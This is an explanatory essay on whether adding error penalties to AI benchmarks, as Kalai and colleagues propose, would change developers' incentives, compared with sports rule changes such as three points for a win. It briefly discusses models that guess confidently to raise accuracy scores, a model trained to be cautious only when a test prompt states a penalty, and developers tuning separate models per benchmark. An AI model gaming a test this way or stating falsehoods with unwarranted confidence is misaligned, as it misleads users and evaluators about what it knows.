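# Can changing how a leading benchmark is scored change what AI developers optimise for?

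## How a scoring rule shapes what competitors do

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, and public leaderboards rank models by their scores. Most benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI that writes text, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this is one reason models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence, and proposed that the leading benchmarks deduct points for such errors. Whether developers would then build different models depends on how the new scoring changes their incentives. Sports leagues and exam boards have faced similar questions when changing how they award points, and in many cases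 economists have measured how competitors responded.

### How scores get into a model

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data combined with a metric, which determines how far an output counts as a success. The scoring rule is part of the metric, so an organiser can change it without changing the test data. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, could keep all 14,042 of its college-level multiple-choice questions under a new scoring rule, and the ranking of models might still change.

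Benchmark scores can influence a model because developers check them while they are still building it. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run them regularly throughout a model's development. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes the practice in unusual detail. The team assembled a suite of 43 tasks for making development decisions, with an easier part for experiments on small models and a main part for decisions about the final training run. It also kept four benchmarks out of the suite to guard against fitting the model too closely to the tests used to guide its development, which suggests that those tests strongly influence the model.

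A team with two candidate mixtures of training data can train a small model on each, compare the scores and keep the mixture that scores higher. It can choose between training methods, and between finished versions to release, in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say that developers in effect optimise scores at all these stages. If guessing raises the score, versions that guess more will tend to win the comparisons, even if nobody wants a model that guesses.

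Developers also use scores to sell their models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that chief executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

### The break-even probability

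A scoring rule turns each outcome into points. For a question-and-answer benchmark there are three outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer, and an abstention, which means declining to answer. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. A model whose answer has probability p of being right will score, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

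Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, that is, when p(1 + L) > L, or

**p > L / (1 + L).**

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Kalai and colleagues use penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The last two columns of the table below give the average score per question for a model that answers with a 60% and an 80% chance of being right, respectively.

| Error penalty L | Break-even probability | Average score at p = 0.6 | Average score at p = 0.8 |
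|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Most benchmarks now have no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and any answer that might be right is worth giving. At L = 3, the 60% model should abstain and the 80% model should answer. At L = 9, both should abstain.

An organiser can get the same behaviour without negative scores by giving nothing for an error and partial credit for an abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, as with a penalty of 3. The same calculation applies to contests without questions. If a risky attempt earns *a* when it succeeds and *b* when it fails, and the safe alternative earns *s*, the attempt has the higher expected score when its chance of success exceeds (*s* − *b*)/(*a*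 − *b*). A football team that is level with ten minutes left faces this kind of choice when it decides whether to attack or settle for the draw.

All this assumes a competitor who wants the highest average score and who knows p. Knowing p is a strong assumption. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A badly calibrated model can lose points by following the formula. If it puts its chance of being right at 80% on questions where it is right 60% of the time, then under a penalty of 3 it will answer, expecting to gain 0.2 points a question, and will lose an average of 0.6.

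### From a new rule to new behaviour

Sprinting severely penalises one kind of error, the false start. According to Kendall and Lenten's *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (2016), some runners used to jump the gun on purpose to unsettle their rivals, when officials disqualified an athlete only for a second false start. From 2003, the first false start put the whole field on warning, and the next runner to false-start was disqualified. Since January 2010, a single false start has meant immediate disqualification. Kendall and Lenten judge that the change worked as intended, though they give no counts. But it also led to Usain Bolt's disqualification from the 100 metres final at the 2011 World Championships.

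Several conditions favoured the sprint rule. The runners cared about staying in the race, could hardly miss the new penalty, and were able to wait for the gun. No trick offered the same advantage with less effort. If any of these conditions is missing, a new rule may have little effect or an unintended one.

The condition organisers most easily take for granted is that competitors care about the score. Kendall and Lenten point out that administrators want entertainment and profit, while an athlete typically wants to win. Points change how competitors play only to the extent that they affect something competitors already want. Similarly, an AI developer has more reason to pursue a high score that customers will see than one in an obscure table.

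Noticing a scoring rule is less simple for AI than for athletes, because both the developer and the model could respond to it. Kalai and colleagues note that benchmark organisers have traditionally applied error penalties when scoring answers, without showing them to the model. A developer who reads the rules can still train the next model differently, but the model taking the test can adjust only if the question states the penalty.

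How strongly competitors respond to a scoring rule may depend on their ability, as an example from rugby suggests. From the 2003–04 season, teams in the group stage of the European Cup earned a bonus point for scoring four or more tries. Butler and Butler, in *Incentives and Unintended Consequences*, summarise a study of the results by Robert Butler, Lenten and Massey. Home teams became more likely to score four tries. Away teams responded much more weakly, and became significantly more likely to score a fourth try only in matches where they already had three. The summary does not explain the gap, but a likely reason is that away teams, which win less often, lacked the ability to score the extra tries. Neither home nor away teams became more likely to score a fifth try, which earned no further bonus.

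Competitors can also respond to a scoring rule by taking shortcuts. In Australian football, defenders under pressure can put the ball through the posts they are defending, which concedes one point (a "rushed behind") but gives their team possession. In 2006 the league let players restart more quickly after such a score, which Kendall and Lenten believe made rushed behinds more attractive. Teams used them more over the next two years, and Hawthorn conceded eleven in winning the 2008 Grand Final. In 2009 the league banned them except under immediate pressure. AI developers have shortcuts too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind the company's Llama 4 models used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

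### When the score and the goal come apart

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

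*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Two of them can affect accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The first is imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some who play badly. In the second, hard optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Among models that guess about equally often, the one with the higher accuracy probably knows more. But once developers select for accuracy, they can raise it by having models abstain less often, and then a higher score need not mean more knowledge.

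Economists studying pay reached a related result. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer whose worker has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, some easier to measure than others. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

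To reconstruct the opponents' case, suppose an hour of work takes the same effort from the teacher whichever task it goes to. Moving an hour from essay-writing to test preparation then takes no extra effort, and the teacher earns the difference between what the two tasks pay. If the employer cannot measure progress in writing, it cannot pay for it, so any bonus on test scores pulls hours away from writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task is available. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. The argument depends on this competition between tasks, and the distortion shrinks where practice at one task also improves the other.

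They also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Similarly, someone who wants AI models to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing can add a new test that rewards this or change existing tests so that they stop rewarding guesses. The proposal to penalise errors on the leading benchmarks takes the second approach.

### How to tell whether a rule change worked

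Comparing behaviour before and after a scoring change can mislead badly, because other things change as well. Butler and Butler found that goals in football declined steadily over four decades, during which leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Someone who compared only the years before and after might blame the new rule for a fall that was part of a longer trend.

The effect of a rule change is hard to isolate. Organisers tend to act when things look bad, and a bad spell may end by itself. They also rarely change one thing at a time. Kendall and Lenten count 51 rule changes in Australian football in the two decades after the league set up its rules committee in 1994, with only one year free of them. A shift in play during those years could have many causes.

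A control group of comparable games or competitors that the new rule did not affect helps with most of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that draws fall from 30% to 24% of matches in a league that changes its points, and from 29% to 26% in a similar league that does not. Looking only at the first league would suggest that the rule reduced draws by six percentage points. But draws fell by three points in the second league without a new rule, so the better estimate of the rule's effect is three points. This estimate is sound only if the draw rates in both leagues would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. Researchers can check that in part by seeing whether the two rates moved in parallel in earlier years.

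In 1973 baseball's American League began to let teams name a "designated hitter" to bat in place of the pitcher. The National League did not do so for decades, which made it an unusually good control group. Batting averages in the American League were consistently higher afterwards, as intended, but its pitchers also hit more batters with the ball. Economists have suggested that this is because a pitcher who never bats need not fear being hit in revenge. Kendall and Lenten consider the evidence from before 1997 the cleanest, because that year teams from the two leagues began to play each other in the regular season and the control group was no longer fully separate.

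A sharp starting date also makes a rule's effect easier to identify, because slow trends in fitness, tactics or money rarely cause a sudden change in the week the rule begins. Competitors who hear of the rule in advance can blur that change by adapting early. Sometimes the rule itself provides a comparison. If European rugby had simply become more open after 2003, fifth tries should have become more likely along with fourth ones. They did not, and since the bonus rewarded only the fourth try, this is better evidence for the bonus's effect than the rise in fourth tries alone.

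### Why look at sport?

Sport suits this kind of study because its rules are dated, its competitors act in public, and officials record what they do. The stakes are also high enough that people take the rules seriously. Sport is still only what Butler and Butler call a "partially controlled environment". Kendall and Lenten set out to collect rules that went wrong, so their catalogue is weak evidence of how often that happens. For a rough estimate, Butler and Butler cite a review by Arias, Argudo and Alonso, who claim that more than a third of the rule changes they considered missed their goal.

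AI development may differ from sport because developers choose which benchmarks to put in their announcements, whereas a football club cannot leave its defeats out of the league table. A developer that disliked a new error penalty could stop reporting the benchmark that used it. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by model providers as common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treated a benchmark as important evidence of capability when at least two of five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, had independently chosen to report it in their release reports.

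It is less clear how far such choices distort estimates of models' capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one leading lab had publicly reported and once from benchmarks that none had. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting them strategically. The test was coarse, because one public mention by one lab was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, and it could easily miss a developer that left out a single unflattering score.

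## The proposal to penalise confident errors on AI benchmarks

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued for new scoring in a September 2025 preprint and in a revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Vempala works at Georgia Tech, and the other three did the work at OpenAI. All four argue that training leaves gaps in a language model's knowledge, and that accuracy scoring rewards guesses in those gaps. They think adding hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guesses, so the main benchmarks have to change.

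### Where the false statements come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a pretrained model will make errors even if every sentence it learned from was true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing statements with sorting them into true and false. A model can be used to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false birthdays, but it will rarely misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

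For facts with no pattern behind them, the result takes a simple form:

**hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.**

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed by counting the items that appeared in it only once. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that answers questions about those missing birthdays as readily as people do in its training text can only guess. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats capitals many times.

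The result assumes that the model is well calibrated. Pretraining tends to produce calibration, but developers don't have to preserve it afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the preprint, Vempala said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The theorem therefore explains how hallucinations start, but not why they persist in finished products, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to scoring.

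### Why accuracy favours a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and truthful. Several methods are known to reduce hallucination at this stage. Kalai and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that developers usually judge the results by accuracy.

Scoring by accuracy doesn't penalise errors, so guessing gives a model a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", which earns nothing, however unsure the model is. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

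On SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is more accurate than its newer GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and declined to answer 63.2%. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

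To find out how common this kind of scoring is, the authors looked at four popular leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks. The other two each cover a single benchmark: SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Of the ten benchmarks used across the four leaderboards, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

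The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination. AI graders can also encourage bluffing because they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

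The survey fairly represents the benchmarks that got the most attention in mid-2025, but it is small. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. One test of social bias asks who probably planted a bomb when the model knows only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. Right-or-wrong marking also matters less on some of the nine benchmarks than on others. IFEval checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing at least 300 words without a comma. Following such instructions requires little factual knowledge, so an error penalty would probably not make the model more honest.

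### Why not just add a test for hallucination?

Benchmarks for hallucination already exist, and Kalai and colleagues expect little from adding more. They give the example of a model that starts too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single test, because dropping the word does not lower the model's score on anything else. But a model that stops guessing loses points on every benchmark that counts only right answers. If a developer adds one hallucination test to nine such benchmarks, making the model more cautious would improve its score on the new test but lower its scores on the other nine.

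This argument is sensible, but it counts benchmarks without considering how much each one influences developers' decisions, and the authors have no data on that. One hallucination test that large customers watched closely could matter more than several accuracy benchmarks that they ignored. The limited evidence available does support the authors. They quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

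SimpleQA's history suggests that even when a benchmark distinguishes errors from abstentions, developers and leaderboards still need to publish a score that uses the distinction. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and said that an ideal model would not attempt questions when it was not confident of the answer. Developers could have reported all three figures, but accuracy is often the headline number, as Kalai and colleagues note, citing Google's announcement of Gemini 3.

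### Putting the scoring rule in the question

The authors propose adding the scoring rule to each question in existing benchmarks, which makes it an "open rubric" question. For example, a question might come with the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) The authors acknowledge that error penalties are an old idea. Their contribution is telling the model about the penalty, and doing so on the benchmarks that developers already use.

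Stating the penalty in the question makes sense because the harm done by an error depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, is less serious than inventing the number of people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. If a benchmark deducted 3 points per error without disclosing it, a model tuned for a 1-point penalty would lose to a more cautious one, and its developer could fairly object that the number was arbitrary. When the question states the penalty, every model faces the same task, and one model can be the best at every penalty. Organisers can also ask the same questions with different penalties to see whether a model becomes more careful as the penalty rises.

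An open rubric can describe a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L creates the same incentives as a reward of

**t = L / (1 + L)**

for saying "I don't know". To see why, start with the reward version, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtract t from all three, which gives 1 − t, 0 and −t. Then divide by 1 − t, which gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), and the last of these equals −L. Subtracting the same amount for every question and dividing by a positive number cannot change which model comes first. The table below shows three invented models on ten questions, with a penalty of 3 and the matching reward of 0.75.

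| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy points | Points with penalty of 3 | Points with reward of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Bold | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | −2 | 7 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The bold model ranks first on accuracy. With either the penalty or the reward, the cautious model ranks first, the silent one second and the bold one last.

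The two versions differ in their effect when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. The gap between the cautious and the bold model is 4 points with the penalty and 1 point with the reward. In general, a penalty of L spreads scores 1 + L times as widely as the reward does. A penalty of 9 would spread one benchmark's scores ten times as widely, and that benchmark could then dominate the average. The reward would therefore suit an organiser who wanted to keep the benchmarks' weights roughly equal.

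### What changed between the preprint and the *Nature* paper

*Nature* received the manuscript in July 2025, before the preprint came out, and accepted it in April 2026. The main argument, the survey and the theorem about pretraining survived review. The preprint's "explicit confidence targets" became open rubrics, and the authors now prefer to describe the rule as a reward for abstaining, which they think is easier to understand. They also added an experiment; the preprint, which Vempala described as "entirely theoretical", had none.

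The *Nature* version also gives more space to open rubrics with no penalty, in which the question tells the model that only right answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The original ranking had penalised GPT-5-mini for being cautious when it hadn't been told to guess. An organiser could therefore remove much of the disadvantage cautious models face when ranked by accuracy by stating the rule, without deducting any points. Benchmark organisers would be easier to persuade to do this than to adopt negative marks, but it would also do less, since a model that always guessed would still lose nothing by it.

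### The SimpleQA experiment

The experiment tests whether a developer who tried a method for reducing hallucination would see the score go up or down. In February 2026 the authors ran four leading models (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

The method was a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. If not, it said "I don't know". The idea is that a model will usually repeat an answer it knows but often change one it guessed. The authors chose this check because it is simple, and they say that more effective ones exist.

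They tested each model with and without the check. In one condition, the model saw only the question. Its answers could not depend on a penalty it had not been told about, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them at each penalty, as they explain in the notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*. In the other, the model was also told of a reward for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

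| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

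With no penalty and no stated rule, which is how most benchmarks work now, the check lowered all four scores, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores on the same answers.

Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the score at L = 1 is that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. The check reduced this from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini lost the most right answers per error avoided, about 10 for every 19, but the check would still raise its score if the penalty for an error were more than about half a point. For the other three models, a penalty of somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4 would be enough. So on this benchmark, a penalty far milder than 3 or 9 would reverse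 a developer's choice.

The small gains with a stated rule and no penalty come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so the authors had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The result shows that a second answer can be useful when the stated rule favours guessing, but not that a check which makes models abstain can also raise their accuracy.

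At the two highest penalties, 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the stakes. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have outscored all of them. To break even at a penalty of 3, a model needs three right answers for each wrong one, and these models gave too many low-confidence answers. They mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. SimpleQA may exaggerate the problem. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* notes that the questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4, and models might be less overconfident on easier ones.

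The experiment shows that a developer guided by accuracy would reject this particular check, and that the same developer would accept it if guided by a score that penalises errors. It does not show that developers would follow the scores in practice, since no developer chose anything and nobody trained a model on the new scores. The authors call the experiment "stylized". They also did not adjust for the cost of the check, which needs two answers and a judgement where an ordinary reply needs one answer. A company serving millions of users might turn it down for that reason alone. It is also not certain which model version produced the second row of the table, because the notes to the code list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5.

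SimpleQA is also close to an ideal case for this kind of scoring, because its questions are short and have one right answer. The authors would also like stated penalties on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where a model has to repair software. A consistency check would be harder to run there, because two quite different repairs can both work.

### Do accuracy scores explain why models still guess?

The weakest part of the argument is the link between benchmark scores and model behaviour. In a post announcing the preprint, Kalai and colleagues conceded that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The scores are supposed to act indirectly, by influencing which version of a model developers choose. Abbott responded to the post with "I don't buy it" in *Why language models hallucinate — according to OpenAI*.

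The mechanism is plausible, given how closely developers watch benchmark scores, but the authors do not measure it. That would require something like a comparison of two groups of similar models, one selected for accuracy and the other for a score that penalises errors. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring and how much from the difficulty of preventing it. A model may guess because it cannot detect its own uncertainty, and a new scoring rule would not fix that by itself.

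OpenAI's own example counts somewhat against the theory. GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, but OpenAI released it anyway and published both models' error rates, which made the newer one look better. At least one developer was therefore willing to give up some accuracy for far fewer errors while the leaderboards still used the old rules. This is one benchmark and one pair of models, and GPT-5-mini may have done better on other tests that OpenAI cared about more, but the example suggests that accuracy scores are one pressure among several. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and claim only that better measurement may now matter as much as better models for reducing them further.

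They have a better answer to the objection that hallucination will disappear by itself as models become more accurate. Some questions have no answer that a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. A search engine helps only when the search succeeds, and accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when it fails.

One serious reservation the authors raise about open rubrics is that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, for example, does not specify a penalty for errors. A benchmark that does not state its penalties is closer to ordinary use, and with suitable penalties it could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. But organisers would have to decide how serious each mistake is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid.

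If the penalty appears in every test question, a developer can raise the score by training the model to be careful whenever a penalty appears in the prompt. The model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, which don't mention penalties, might hardly change. Hiding the penalty would make this harder, because the test questions would look like any others, but it would bring back the complaint that nobody agreed to the size of the penalty.

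## Three points for a win in football, and a change of penalties in judo

Football leagues long gave two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. In 1981 the English Football League began giving three points for a win, after crowds had fallen by almost half from their peak in the 1950s. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, used the new scale at the 1994 World Cup in the United States, where it feared that audiences would dislike draws. Most other leagues changed in the mid-1990s. Officials hoped that teams would attack more, and that this would lead to more goals, fewer draws and larger crowds.

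Reade and van Ours (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions Matter*, describe the reasoning in England. Under the old scale, a visiting team that defended and drew two matches earned two points, the same as a team that attacked, won one and lost the other. Under the new scale, the attacking team earned three. This makes gambling more attractive, the opposite of what an error penalty does on an AI benchmark. But in both cases the organisers change only the points and rely on competitors to adapt. Economists have studied the football change in dozens of leagues.

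### A level match and a one-goal lead

Suppose a team is level near the end of a match. It can settle for a draw, which earns one point, or attack so openly that one side will win. If its chance of winning is p, attacking earns 2p points on average under the old scale and 3p under the new one. The break-even probability therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A team with a 40% chance of winning should have taken the draw before the change and should attack after it.

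Most attacks are less drastic and may still leave the match drawn. Let attacking raise a team's chance of winning by x and its chance of losing by y. Turning a draw into a win gains one point under the old scale and two under the new one, while turning a draw into a defeat costs one point under both. Attacking pays when

**x > y** with two points for a win, and when **2x > y** with three.

An attack that raises a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and its chance of losing by 15 lowers its average points by 0.05 under the old scale, with two points for a win, but raises them by 0.05 under the new one, with three.

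The incentive is weaker when the two teams are rivals for the same place in the table, because the gap between their totals is what matters to them. A win and a defeat shift that gap by three points in opposite directions, and a draw leaves it unchanged, so the break-even probability is 1/2 under both scales. In a league of twenty, though, each opponent is only one of nineteen rivals, and a team's own total usually matters more.

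The new scale encourages a team to be cautious once it takes the lead. If it concedes an equaliser, it now loses two points instead of one. Another goal makes the win safer but earns no extra points. The leading team may therefore bring on defenders, waste time or foul.

Level teams may also become more cautious. *Do the Three-Point Victory and Golden Goal Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2004) presents a game-theoretic model in which level teams attack more towards the end of a match but may defend more at the beginning. A team that concedes early loses the option of going for the win later, and that option is worth more under the three-point rule. The overall effect can be more defensive play. A later model by Haugen predicted more attacking overall, so theory alone does not settle whether the rule encourages attacking play.

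The new scale also gives some opponents a reason to cooperate. Two teams that play each other twice in a season earn two points each if they draw both matches. If they agree to win one each instead, they earn two points each under the old scale and three under the new one. The economist Oleksandr Shepotylo has examined this incentive for match-fixing.

### Spain: more attacking, more fouls and no more goals

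In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear predicted that larger prizes would encourage sabotage, meaning effort spent on lowering a rival's performance instead of raising one's own. When pay depends on beating a rival, a bigger prize increases the return on anything that helps to win, including sabotage. In an invented example, a foul by a leading team lowers the chance of an equaliser by one percentage point. The foul saves the team 0.01 points on average when a win is worth two points and a draw one, and 0.02 when a win is worth three. If the risk of a card is equivalent to losing 0.015 points, the foul is worth committing only when a win is worth three.

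Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's *Sabotage in Tournaments* found this pattern in Spain. It compared league matches in 1994–95, the last season of the old scale, with those in 1998–99. The control group was the same teams' matches in a cup competition whose rewards had not changed. After the change, teams took more shots and won more corners, but they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, and the number of goals stayed the same. When ahead, they used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Teams that fouled more drew smaller crowds at their rivals' stadiums, and the rule reduced attendance, which officials had hoped to raise.

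In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009) objected to the choice of seasons. By 1998–99 FIFA had made a tackle from behind a sending-off offence, so some of the change in fouls and cards might reflect the stricter law. But the law presumably covered cup matches too, in which case the comparison with the cup should remove most of its effect.

In their own study, del Corral and colleagues compared red cards, which hurt a team far more than yellow ones, in the adjacent seasons 1994–95 and 1995–96. Red cards for leading teams rose from 0.07 to 0.13 a match, or from about 27 in the first season to about 60 in the second. For trailing teams they fell from 0.20 to 0.16 a match. After adjusting for the teams, the referee and other features of the match, the researchers found no clear change in the overall likelihood of a red card, because the rise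 among leading teams and the fall among trailing teams cancelled out.

This study had no control group, and it made the doubtful assumption that referees applied the rules as before. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, found that Spanish referees favoured home teams by shortening close matches when the home team led and lengthening them when it trailed. This bias changed when the reward for winning rose, so the referees' use of cards may have changed too.

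### Why the studies disagree

Researchers studying the same German league have reached different conclusions about the three-point rule. Dilger and Geyer's *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?* compared the league with the German cup. It found evidence for the effects they expected, which were fewer draws, more narrow wins and more defensive play by leading teams. Lee and Parinduri's *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* (2013) questioned the use of the cup as a control group. The shares of draws in the two competitions had begun to diverge before the rule changed. Afterwards, league draws did not fall at once, while cup draws increased over time for separate reasons. A rise in cup draws can make the rule appear to have reduced league draws even if nothing in the league has changed.

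Lee and Parinduri fitted a smooth curve to the results of 9,560 matches played between 1980 and 2010 in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. They used no control group, but looked for a sudden jump in 1995, when the points changed, because slow trends would be unlikely to cause one. The share of matches with a winner rose by about one percentage point, and second-half goals rose by 0.12 a match, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The only clear effect was that teams behind at half-time scored 0.12 more goals in the second half, an increase of 15%. Even this could be due to chance, because they tested more than a dozen outcomes.

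Their method can detect only a change that arrives quickly. If coaches needed several years to adapt, the effect would appear as part of the curve's trend. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta waited until 1998–99 to allow for gradual adjustment, whereas del Corral and colleagues argued that football teams copy successful tactics quickly. The estimates were also too imprecise to distinguish an extra second-half goal every eight matches from chance, though an effect of that size would matter to spectators.

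Differences in method do not explain all of the disagreement. In Italy's top division, Alfano and colleagues also looked for a jump at the rule change, and concluded that teams had become more inclined to play for a win. Dilger and Froböse (2018), in *Effects of the Three-Point Rule in German Amateur Football*, found significantly fewer draws and more goals in Westphalia's amateur leagues after 1995.

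The apparent effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Goals reflect both attack and defence, so they can stay level while the way teams play changes a great deal, as happened in Spain. In England's top division, the average rose only from 2.5 goals a match in the decade before the change to 2.6 in the decade after. In a separate study of English matches, Palacios-Huerta found that the spread of goals changed but the average did not.

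Averages can also hide differences between strong and weak teams. Guedes and Machado studied Portugal's top division and found that underdogs became more defensive. Accounts of their result differ on the favourites. Del Corral and colleagues report that they found favourites scored more goals, while Lee and Parinduri report that they found an effect only on underdogs. An underdog might not attack because a team with a 20% chance of winning an open match can expect only 0.6 points from it, even with three points for a win, while a draw is worth one point. If its stronger opponent now attacks more, the underdog may do best to defend more.

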